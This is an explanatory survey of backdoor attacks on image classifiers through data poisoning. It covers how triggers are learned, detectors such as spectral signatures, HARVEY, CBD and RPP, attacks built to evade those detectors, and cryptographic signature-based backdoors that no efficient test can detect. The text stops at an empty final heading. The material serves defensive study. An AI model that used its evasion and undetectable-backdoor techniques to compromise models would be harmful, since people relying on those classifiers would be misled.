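# Backdoor-free image classifiers as a security goal under stealthy data poisoning

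## What a backdoor is and what "backdoor-free" can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the kinds of road sign. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the classifier give an answer an attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. Without the trigger, the classifier behaves normally. Attackers usually plant the rule through data poisoning, which means altering, adding or relabelling some of the examples the classifier learns from. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard demonstration. Its backdoored street-sign classifier handled ordinary signs about as well as an honestly trained one, but labelled a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

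Anyone who buys, downloads or trains a classifier would like it to be backdoor-free, which can mean at least three different requirements. A model can meet one of them while failing another, so it matters which ones a defence achieves.

### How a network learns a trigger

A neural network classifier is a function $F_\Theta$ that turns the pixel values of an image into a list of probabilities, one per class; the class with the highest probability is the answer. $\Theta$ stands for the network's weights, often millions of numbers. The network works in layers, and its internal activations for a given image form a vector, the image's representation. Training starts from a set of images $x_i$ with labels $z_i$ and looks for the weights that make the total error smallest:

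$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the network's output and the label. Nobody can minimize the sum of these losses exactly at realistic sizes, so the trainer feeds in small batches of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to lower the loss. Afterwards the trainer measures accuracy on a validation set of images kept out of training. The sum contains no information about where each pair came from, so an attacker's pair moves the weights in the same way as a legitimate one.

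CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added a small red square to a random 1% of these images and changed their labels to class 0. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker controls, is therefore 1%, or 500 images. About 50 of the 500 already belonged to class 0, and the other 450 or so now have false labels. This increases class 0 to about 5,450 examples, roughly one in eleven of which has a red square.

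Those 450 images show birds, ships, trucks and other objects, all wrongly labeled as class 0. The network can't predict that label from the objects, but the red square predicts it every time. Since clean images lack the square, learning to associate it with class 0 does not increase the loss on the other 49,500.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests 12 attacks against 16 defences, tracked this process during training. In most cases the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, which suggests that the network learns the simple link from trigger to label before the harder links from objects to their classes. Poisoned images also push the weights in more similar directions than clean images do, probably because they all lead to a single class. They push harder too, since the network must give the same label to images that look nothing alike. The BadNets patch is an exception.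 On CIFAR-10 it can be as small as the 3×3 white square in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. The network eventually learns this backdoor well, but more slowly than it learns the clean images, probably because the random changes routinely made to training images disturb so small a patch.

A backdoor attack can succeed with very few poisoned images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with 75 poisoned images, a rate of 0.15%. But an attack can also use too few. With a different trigger, a faint picture blended over the whole image, *BackdoorBench* found that 50 poisoned images affected the weights too weakly to dominate training.

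In a handwritten-digit classifier, Gu and colleagues also found first-layer filters that recognised the trigger. They found no such filters in the street-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set, so the number of red squares varied from model to model. The more red squares a model had trained on, the more strongly it favoured the attacker's label on triggered images. Its output on clean images did not change, which is why ordinary testing misses the attack.

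### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a test set, with $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

If the model from the worked example correctly labels 9,300 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images when they carry no trigger, its clean accuracy is 93%. If it puts 8,900 of the 9,000 test images from outside class 0 into class 0 once the red square is added, the attack success rate is about 99%. This rate leaves out class 0's own images because a model with no backdoor also puts those into class 0, and would score about 10% if they counted.

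Even with that correction, a backdoor-free model has an attack success rate above zero. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) reports a rate of 0.66% for its method on unpoisoned data and attributes this to ordinary mistakes. A rough calculation gives a rate of similar size. If a ten-class model misclassifies 7.5% of images and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.8% of images to any given wrong class.

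On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues' poisoned networks had error rates on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a network trained only on clean images, which was 99.5% accurate. In the variant that turned one chosen digit into another, the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it. For street signs, the poisoned networks' average accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.1% to 90.2% across three sticker designs, against 90.0% for the clean network, and more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker were classified as speed limits. When Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They used far more poison than later work did, and reported that the digit attack succeeded "even if" poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

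### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

A claim that a model is safe should specify what the attacker can do. Gu and colleagues considered a user who chooses a network's structure and has an outside company train it and return the weights. The company may add false examples, change training settings such as the step size, or write weights by hand. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level.

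Much of the poisoning literature assumes a weaker attacker. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) considers one who can corrupt data but cannot touch the training process. In its theory, the attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. A trigger of a given size works best when it shifts images in the direction where clean examples thin out fastest, because few clean examples there contradict the attacker's label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) restricts the attacker further, to falsifying labels. Every training image is then genuine, so a defender cannot detect the attack by inspecting only the images.

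Attackers can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) hid one in the structure of the network. When the trigger appeared, the accuracy of the best model with this backdoor on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.2% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing. The best model with BadNets poisoning fell from 81.2% to 10.1%, and the best with hand-edited weights fell from 77.0% to 19.6%. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an even narrower route, in which a trainer who controls the random numbers used by the training algorithm could insert a backdoor through them, even if a user could verify that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm.

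Defenders, like attackers, have different capabilities. Some hold the training data and can filter it before or during training. Others receive a finished model, and papers usually assume they also have a small set of clean images. Abbasi and colleagues further distinguish white-box defenders, who can read the model's weights and structure, from black-box defenders, who can only submit images and read the outputs. The assumption of a small clean set is questionable. The fine-tuning defences in *BackdoorBench* retrain the suspect model on clean images equal to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. To be sure that those images are clean, a defender must either already be able to recognise poisoned images on a small scale or have a supplier the attacker cannot reach.

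The last part of the threat model is whether the poisoned images' labels look right. BadNets poisoning is dirty-label, meaning that the altered images carry wrong labels, and *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* points out that most of these are obviously wrong to a human viewer. In clean-label poisoning the labels look right, so the attacker can only poison images from the target class. On CIFAR-10, this caps the poisoning rate at 10% of the training set, and 500 poisoned images make up a tenth of one class.

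This disguise weakens the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues compared several attacks at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, on models that classified about 86 to 87% of clean images correctly. Two dirty-label attacks cut accuracy on triggered images to 19.9% and 49.6%, while a clean-label attack left it at 75.6%. Clean-label attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker may alter images more visibly. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) tested an established clean-label attack on two networks at a 1% poisoning rate. The attack succeeded on 12% and 18% of images when pixel values could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, and on 80% and 84% when the limit was 32 steps.

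### Three meanings of "backdoor-free", and a rival goal

The word can describe a dataset, the history of a model, or the model's behaviour.

1. *Clean data:* nobody tampered with any training example.
2. *No planted trigger:* training installed no attacker's rule in the model.
3. *No working trigger:* no small fixed change to the input steers the model to a chosen answer, whatever the origin of the weakness.

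*Mellivora Capensis* uses "backdoor-free" to describe a way of training on a dataset that already contains poison, so the term cannot mean clean data in that paper. A company that audits its image suppliers and then advertises a backdoor-free model may mean only that its training data is clean.

A classifier trained on clean data can still have a working trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for one in VGG16, a publicly available network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found a patch of about 22×22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture's area, that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class when added to them. A trigger like this, which nobody planted, is a natural backdoor. The patch in a deliberately poisoned ImageNet model that they examined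 was about five times as large.

Training on poisoned data does not always give a model a working backdoor. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) trained models on CIFAR-10 data containing BadNets poison, using a procedure that separates suspect examples from trusted ones during training. Over five runs, the models averaged 92.5% clean accuracy and a 1.9% attack success rate. By the rough calculation above, a backdoor-free model with that accuracy would have a rate near 0.8%, so the trained models may retain a trace of the attacker's rule, but the attacker could not use it to control their predictions.

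The attacks through network structure and random numbers are examples of the remaining combination, a planted trigger with clean data. Only the absence of a working trigger bears directly on what can happen to a deployed model. It is also the hardest of the three to define, because "small" and "steers" must be quantified. A sticker that covers the whole picture with a photograph of a dog will make any good classifier output "dog", which is not a flaw. Tao and colleagues therefore require that a person still recognise the original object after the change, and that the same transformation work on most of the images the attacker wants misclassified. A usable definition specifies a family of triggers and a threshold $\varepsilon$, and requires every trigger in the family to have an attack success rate below $\varepsilon$.

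Bounded influence is a rival goal that leaves open whether the data contain poison. It requires that a stated amount of poisoning provably cannot change a prediction. If $f_S$ is the classifier that results from training set $S$, then for a test image $x$ and a budget of $k$ examples:

$$f_{S'}(x) = f_S(x) \quad \text{for every } S' \text{ that differs from } S \text{ in at most } k \text{ examples}$$

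A proof of this for one prediction is a certificate. In the worked example, a certificate with $k = 500$ would guarantee this for that image, regardless of what the trigger looked like or how well the attacker had hidden it. Existing methods fall well short of that number. Khaddaj and colleagues note that these methods can certify only against limited numbers of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy. A guarantee about training examples also doesn't protect against a supplier who edits the weights after training.

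### What makes a property a security target

A security target is a property that a defender can state, check and rely on against an attacker who knows the defence. The user in Gu and colleagues' story required at least 90% accuracy on a validation set, which is clear and takes minutes to check. But the user could not rely on it, because the attacker knew about the check and built a backdoored model that passes it.

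An attacker who designs the attack with the defence in mind is an adaptive attacker, and Abbasi and colleagues want defensive claims tested against such attackers. Such testing matters because defences rest on assumptions that an attacker may be able to violate, and Khaddaj and colleagues identified these assumptions for several families of defence. Some defences, for instance, assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster among the network's representations, and an attacker who knows this can craft poison that does not separate. A low attack success rate against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore evidence about those attacks, but it is not enough to call the model backdoor-free.

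To check that data is clean, a defender needs trustworthy originals for comparison or some way to recognise tampering in the images themselves. Frequency-stealthy attacks make tampering harder to recognise because their traces are hard to see in both the pixels and the frequency spectrum, which represents the image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail.

"No planted trigger" is an awkward target because it depends on the model's history. Two models could have identical weights, one because an attacker arranged it and the other through ordinary training, and no examination of the weights would tell them apart. A defender can check for a working trigger by searching for one, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out triggers it didn't cover. Bounded influence is checked by a proof, which holds within the budget even if the attacker knows the method. It is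 uncertain whether a real attacker would stay within $k$ examples.

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this situation. Many think poisoned examples leave traces that defenders can use to find and remove them. Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, and they think a general check for backdoors cannot exist. Khaddaj and colleagues regard a planted trigger as one more feature that the network has learned from its data, and they think nobody can single it out without assumptions about the data or the attack. Researchers who work on certificates would limit the effect of any small group of training examples instead of trying to determine whether a backdoor is present.

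## The view that poisoned data can be found and removed

Detector builders reason that a backdoor is useful only if it works on nearly every image that carries the trigger, and that the attacker must achieve this with a few hundred poisoned training images among tens of thousands. The network must therefore learn the trigger easily and give it enough weight to override everything else in the picture. They argue that anything a network learns this readily leaves traces in the trained model, even if a person sees nothing wrong with the images.

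Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied this argument to representations. If an attacker puts a trigger on pictures of cars and labels them "cat", everything else in those pictures counts against "cat", so the network can fit the labels only by amplifying the trigger's signal. The poisoned cars should then lie well apart from the real cats in the last few layers. Tran and colleagues concluded that an undetectable attack would need to stop training from producing this separation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, present the main challenge to this view, but they also suggest a second reason the separation is so common. A network can fit the poison with a shortcut rule that ignores the rest of the image, in which case training doesn't push it to represent a triggered car as anything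 like a cat.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method handles one class at a time. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and then, for each class:

1. collects the representation $R(x_i)$ of every training image with that label;
2. subtracts the class average $\hat{R}$ from each one;
3. finds the direction $v$ along which the resulting vectors vary most;
4. gives each image the score $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction;
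5. removes the images with the highest scores.

The defender guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images a class might contain, removes one and a half times that many, and retrains from scratch on the rest.

Suppose a class has 950 clean images and 50 poisoned ones. Each group varies around its own average with variance 1 in every direction, and the two averages lie 6 units apart. The average of the whole class is then 0.3 units from the clean average and 5.7 from the poisoned one. An image's expected score is its group's variance plus the square of that distance:

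$$\text{clean: } 1 + 0.3^2 \approx 1.1 \qquad \text{poisoned: } 1 + 5.7^2 \approx 33.5$$

The method also has to find the right direction without knowing which images are poisoned. Along the line between the two averages, the variance of the whole class is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 6^2 \approx 2.7$, compared with 1 in any perpendicular direction, so the method finds that line. If both groups follow a bell curve, the 75 highest scores will include nearly all the poisoned images and about 25 clean ones.

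If the averages are only 0.5 apart, the expected scores are about 1.0 and 1.2. The top 75 would then contain about 5 of the 50 poisoned images, compared with about 4 in a random choice of 75. These figures assume that the method finds the right direction, which it probably won't. The variance along the line between the averages is only 1.01, and any ordinary difference among the clean images, such as whether a cat is indoors or outdoors, could easily produce a larger variance in another direction.

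Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups when the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. With unit variance and 5% poison, the required distance is about 11. The method works in the toy case with a gap of 6, but the proof doesn't cover that case because the proof has to allow for distributions much less regular than a bell curve. The required distance grows as the poison gets scarcer, reaching about 35 when 0.5% of the class is poisoned.

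On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, with triggers as small as a single pixel. In 36 runs on a standard network, the removal step eliminated all the poisoned images 20 times, and the worst run left 57 out of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work, so the method depends on the network amplifying the trigger. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" to see whether a more varied class would hide the poison, but the method left at most 6 poisoned images.

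The method can discard clean images. Qi and colleagues report that it removed 15% of a CIFAR-10 training set that contained no poison. It can also miss the poison entirely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and gave the defender the advantage of knowing which class to search. For most of the class pairs, the 135 most suspicious images included no poisoned ones, whereas a random choice would have included about 17. The poisoned images in these classes were less unusual than the clean ones.

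### Other traces in the trained model

Some detectors look for traces of poisoning in the images' frequency spectrum, and Khaddaj and colleagues look for the training images that support the strongest feature in the data. Most other detectors rely on the network's representations or outputs.

Activation clustering also uses representations. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the observation that a poisoned network labels real cats and triggered cars "cat" for different reasons. The defender compresses the representations of each class to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm. K-means produces two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs another test to decide whether the split indicates poison. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural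 Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

Trigger reconstruction is for defenders who have a finished model but no training data. Neural Cleanse, the best-known example, searches for the smallest change, for each class, that makes the model assign images from other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the defender takes that change to be the trigger and can then reject the model or try to repair it.

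Searching for small triggers works only if the real trigger is small, as Khaddaj and colleagues point out. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models, and it flagged 95% of those with a chessboard-pattern trigger but only 35% of those with a BadNets square. It also flagged 20% of the clean CIFAR-10 models and 40% of clean models that classify house numbers. Natural backdoors may explain some of these false alarms, because the search cannot distinguish them from planted ones.

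A third group of methods, prediction-consistency tests, requires only the model's predictions. The defender alters an image, for instance by adding noise or multiplying the pixel values, and checks whether the prediction changes. A trigger has to work on many different images, so a prediction caused by a trigger should survive alterations that would change an ordinary prediction.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared twelve earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 data in which the largest class was twice the size of the smallest. STRIP, an early consistency test, detected 90% of BadNets images but only 11% of images from WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. SCALE-UP, which multiplies the pixel values, detected 96% and 85% respectively, but also flagged 44% and 21% of clean images.

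### Training a backdoored model on purpose

HARVEY strengthens the traces of poisoning that ordinary training leaves, rather than just looking for them. Earlier defences tried to train a clean model on poisoned data and use it to recognise clean images. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) found it much easier to train a model that learns little except the backdoor, and use it to recognise poisoned images.

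HARVEY first trains a network briefly on all the data and calculates a loss for each image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = C\left(1 - p(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's training label and $C$ is a constant. Networks tend to learn poisoned images early, so the half of the images with the lowest loss becomes the first set of suspected poisoned images.

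HARVEY then trains a second network from scratch in 20 rounds. In each round, the network trains on the current suspects and unlearns the images that the previous round classed as clean, by adjusting its weights to get them wrong. HARVEY then splits the images again, classing an image as suspect if its loss is below $C/2$, which means the network gives its label a probability above one half. The lower-loss half of the suspects becomes the training set for the next round, with images added where needed so that every class has some examples.

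By the end, the network is so biased towards the attacker's class that the suspected images also include most of that class's clean images. HARVEY recovers these clean images using the network from the first round, which can still partly recognize ordinary objects. Finally, it trains a normal classifier on all the images it has marked as clean.

HARVEY also switches off the routine random changes to the training images until the final training. These changes can slow the learning of small triggers such as the BadNets patch.

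Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks, most of them at a poisoning rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a common mid-sized network, the undefended models averaged 93.7% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of almost 100%. With HARVEY, these averages were 93.6% and 0.85%. At that accuracy, ordinary mistakes alone would produce a success rate of around 0.7%. Four earlier defences that also need no clean data left average success rates between 11% and 73%. On data without poison, HARVEY lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

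On average, HARVEY found 99.7% of the poisoned images, and about a third of the images it discarded were clean. With 5,000 poisoned images, roughly 15 remain in the training set, but the attacker's trigger no longer works. HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

### What the "certified" detectors guarantee

CBD and RPP both come with theorems, and both use conformal prediction to set the threshold for an alarm. The defender computes the detector's score for a reference set of cases known to be clean, then raises an alarm only for scores more extreme than, say, 95% of those. A new clean case from the same distribution should then cause a false alarm about 5% of the time.

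CBD inspects a finished model, and its user needs only a small set of clean images. It takes one correctly classified image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times and records how often the model predicts each class. It averages these frequencies over the images and takes the largest average as the model's score. In a clean ten-class model whose predictions don't change under the noise, every class averages 0.1, so the score is 0.1. In a model with a small, robust trigger, inputs that get the attacker's label lie close to every image, so some of the noisy copies get that label too. If 40% of the noisy copies of the nine images from other classes get it, the attacker's class averages 0.46. CBD compares the model's score with those of 50 or 100 models that the defender trains on clean images.

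Let $\Delta$ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the sampled images, measured as a Euclidean distance. Let $\pi$ be the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still receive the attacker's label, $\sigma$ the strength of the noise and $s$ the alarm threshold. Xiang and colleagues proved that CBD will raise an alarm if

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\right)$$

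where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, let $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 0.4$. A trigger that works on 95% of noisy copies is then sure to cause an alarm if $\Delta$ is below 1.9. If it works on only 60%, $\Delta$ has to be below 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a 3×3 white square on a mid-grey background has a $\Delta$ of about 2.6, so the guarantee would not cover it in either case.

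If CBD raises no alarm, the user can conclude that no trigger meeting this condition works on the sampled images. This limited form of "no working trigger" holds however the trigger got into the model, but it does not cover larger triggers or triggers that noise disrupts. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that CBD can neither detect nor certify against WaNet, though they show that adding noise to the inputs and taking a majority vote quickly weakens that attack.

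The CBD experiments used 50 random triggers per dataset, all with $\Delta$ of at most 0.75. On CIFAR-10, CBD detected 98% of the backdoored models, all of them covered by the theorem, with 6% false alarms. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, CBD detected 72% of the backdoored models, and the theorem covered 40% of all the backdoored models. With the BadNets square on CIFAR-10, CBD detected half the models, and the theorem covered 5% of the total.

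CBD does better against that square, with 75% detected and 25% covered, if the defender discards the largest fifth of the reference scores as outliers. But for a large reference set, this raises the limit on false alarms from about 5% to $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 24\%$. Xiang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 25%.

RPP examines training images instead of finished models. The defender trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, makes three noisy copies of each image and measures how much the predicted probabilities change on average. The defender then flags an image as poisoned if this change falls below a threshold set using 100 clean images. Lin and colleagues state a theorem that guarantees detection for triggers above a certain size.

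This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The theorem assumes a known upper limit on how much noise changes the prediction for the poisoned image. Lin and colleagues cannot compute that limit, so they use the detection threshold as an estimate. But RPP by definition catches any image whose prediction changes by less than the threshold, so using this estimate means assuming most of what the theorem is supposed to show.

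The limit on false alarms also failed to hold in practice. With 100 reference images and a 5% level, the false alarm rate should be at most about 6%, but Lin and colleagues measured rates from 1.2% to 31.2% across four datasets. The limit is guaranteed only if the reference images and the clean images under test come from the same distribution. The two sets may behave differently here because the preliminary network was trained on the images under test but not on the reference images.

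Both theorems are about whether an alarm goes off, and both assume conditions on a trigger that the defender has never seen. Neither guarantees any prediction, so neither is a certificate in the sense of the first section.

### When poisoned and clean representations overlap

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned and clean images separate in the network's representations, which Qi and colleagues call latent separability. They confirmed that this held for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, then designed two attacks, one with a blended trigger and one with patches, to make the representations overlap. The attacker controls only the data and has no access to training. Each attack used 150 images with the attacker's label (0.3% of the training set) and some correctly labelled images.

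The tests covered four detectors, including SCAn, another clustering method, and SPECTRE, a stronger variant of spectral signatures. The table gives the share of the poison that each detector removed and, for the two new attacks, the attack's success rate after retraining on the remaining data.

| Detector | Poison removed, six earlier attacks | Poison removed, blended / patch attack | Attack success after retraining, blended / patch |
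|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% / 10% | 62% / 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% / 0% | 76% / 98% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% / 0% | 78% / 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% / 0% | 69% / 95% |

The SPECTRE results matter most because SPECTRE was close to perfect against the earlier attacks, and a defender who had tested it only on those would have had good reason to trust it. It barely reduced the success of the two new attacks, which worked on 76.5% and 97.5% of triggered images without any defence. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of a network trained without poison.

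A backdoor can therefore be useful without leaving the particular trace that these detectors need. This undermines Tran and colleagues' idea that the separation is a barrier for attackers, at least as a general rule. But some difference remained when Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the boundary that best separated poison from clean images. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove it completely. Earlier attackers had come closer, but they also controlled the training process.

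### How detectors perform against attackers who know about them

Defenders can reply that this disguise makes the attack less effective. With the same number of mislabelled examples, an ordinary blended trigger succeeded on 89% of images and the disguised version on 76.5%, and stronger disguise reduced success to 56.5%. The attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images grew to 1,000. An attacker therefore has to stay within a fairly narrow range, using enough poison to install the backdoor but not so much that the trigger stands out.

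Another reply is to look for a different trace of the poison. Lin and colleagues' comparison includes two attacks that appear, from their names, to be those of Qi and colleagues. On the mildly unbalanced CIFAR-10 data, spectral signatures found 12% and 16% of the poison, while RPP found 87% for both attacks. STRIP, which is older than the attacks, found 85% and 81%, though it also flagged about a quarter of the clean images. A trigger can evidently be unusually resistant to noise even when representations overlap.

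A detection rate of 87% is more useful for cleaning a dataset than for deciding whether it needs cleaning. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and RPP detects 87% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean images, as it did for the patch attack. It would flag about 130 poisoned images and 2,500 clean ones, so only one flagged image in twenty would be poisoned. A defender who discards every flagged image would lose little data and leave about 20 poisoned images. That may be too few for a working backdoor, but the evidence on such small numbers is mixed. In *BackdoorBench*, 50 images were not enough for a blended trigger, while Qi and colleagues reached 70% success with 50.

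RPP's detection rate for the same two attacks fell to 66% and 69%, with 15 to 16% false alarms, when the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Many real collections have classes of unequal size, unlike most benchmark datasets. Lin and colleagues also found that the same number of poisoned images produces a stronger backdoor when the attacker's target is the largest class.

Newer detectors look for additional traces of poisoning. *TED++* (2025) tracks an image's representation through the network's layers and checks whether it leaves a narrow region around the clean images of its class. The paper reports near-perfect detection with only five clean examples per class.

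The best trace of poisoning to look for seems to depend on how the model learns. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* covers CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. An attacker can backdoor these models by poisoning 0.01% of the data. Existing backdoor detectors failed on them, but standard outlier detection worked because poisoned images had far fewer close neighbours among the model's representations than clean images did.

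These results show that defenders can often catch an attack once they know about it. An adaptive attacker would study the detector first, and testing against such attackers is still limited. Lin and colleagues tried two strategies aimed at RPP. The first used fainter triggers and compensated with a 10% poisoning rate. RPP found 99.7% of the poison when classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. The second weakened the link between trigger and label, and detection fell from 90% to 60% over the same range of class imbalance. Lin and colleagues say they do not claim robustness against every adaptive attack.

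Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against an attacker who fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean image. The network learns the copies as easily as the poison, and the attacker hopes that HARVEY will discard them instead. The attack success rate stayed below 2.6%, though clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%. But HARVEY depends on the network learning the backdoor early, and this attack does not make the backdoor harder to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test HARVEY against the attacks by Qi and colleagues, which were designed so that the network could not fit the poison with a simple rule about the trigger.

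## The view that no general test for backdoors can exist

Each detector in the previous section looks for a particular trace of poison, which an adaptive attacker can try to avoid leaving. Cryptographers and statisticians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, no test can work against every attacker.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that nobody will notice by only submitting inputs and reading the answers. For a few simple kinds of network, the trainer can hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. A later paper extends this to any network, provided that sellers scramble their networks before release. These results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. A statistical theorem that doesn't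 need this assumption shows that any detector meant to work against all attacks on data as varied as images will do little better than chance on some combination of clean and poisoned data.

How much these theorems matter for an ordinary image classifier depends on their conditions, above all on whether the attacker controls training or only the data.

### What "undetectable" means

A bank might pay a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and sell customers advice on which digits of an application to change so that the classifier approves it. A bank that knows this could happen would want to test the classifier before using it.

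*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* treats such a backdoor as a pair of programs. One replaces the honest training program and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. The other uses the key to make a small change to any input so that $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer (the definition is for two classes). The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ responds almost identically to $\tilde h$ and to an honestly trained classifier $h$:

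$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

Here $A = 1$ means that the test raises an alarm. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, a security setting comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$ as $n$ grows. An efficient test that raises an alarm on 5% of honest classifiers therefore also raises one on almost exactly 5% of backdoored classifiers.

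A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that can only query the classifier cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if even tests that receive a full description of the classifier, including every weight, cannot detect it. The terms differ only in the tester's access, and the attacker controls the training in both cases.

White-box undetectability also means that no efficient inspection can certify models as backdoor-free, because one that approved the honest models would approve nearly all the backdoored ones too.

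### A trigger that only the key holder can produce

The backdoor that works for any classifier uses a digital signature, the standard way to prove who wrote an electronic message. The signer has a secret key for producing signatures and publishes a second key for checking them. Someone without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

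The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to a finished classifier $h$:

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ, so the two classifiers will agree on every input the tester can think of. The backdoored classifier will also be just as accurate as the original. This holds however the original classifier was trained.

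The change to the image can be tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A 512-bit signature, a common length, would fit into the last binary digits of 512 of them, changing each by at most one step out of 255. With values scaled to between 0 and 1, the total change is at most about 0.09, compared with up to 0.75 in the experiments on CBD, the previous section's detector with a guarantee. But CBD's guarantee covers only triggers that still work with noise added to the image, and a little noise would destroy this signature.

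The same fragility makes the attack less useful in the physical world, because a camera would not preserve the last digit of each colour value. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* notes that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile.

Unlike the yellow Post-it note, this trigger also has no fixed pattern, because each signature depends on the image it signs. Someone who sees a thousand triggered images still can't make another one, which the paper calls non-replicability. Methods such as Neural Cleanse, which search for one small change that works on many images, would not find this trigger either.

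But the construction does not hide the signature check from a white-box tester, who can read the network's weights. Such a tester may be able to find the check, and would then know that the network has a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

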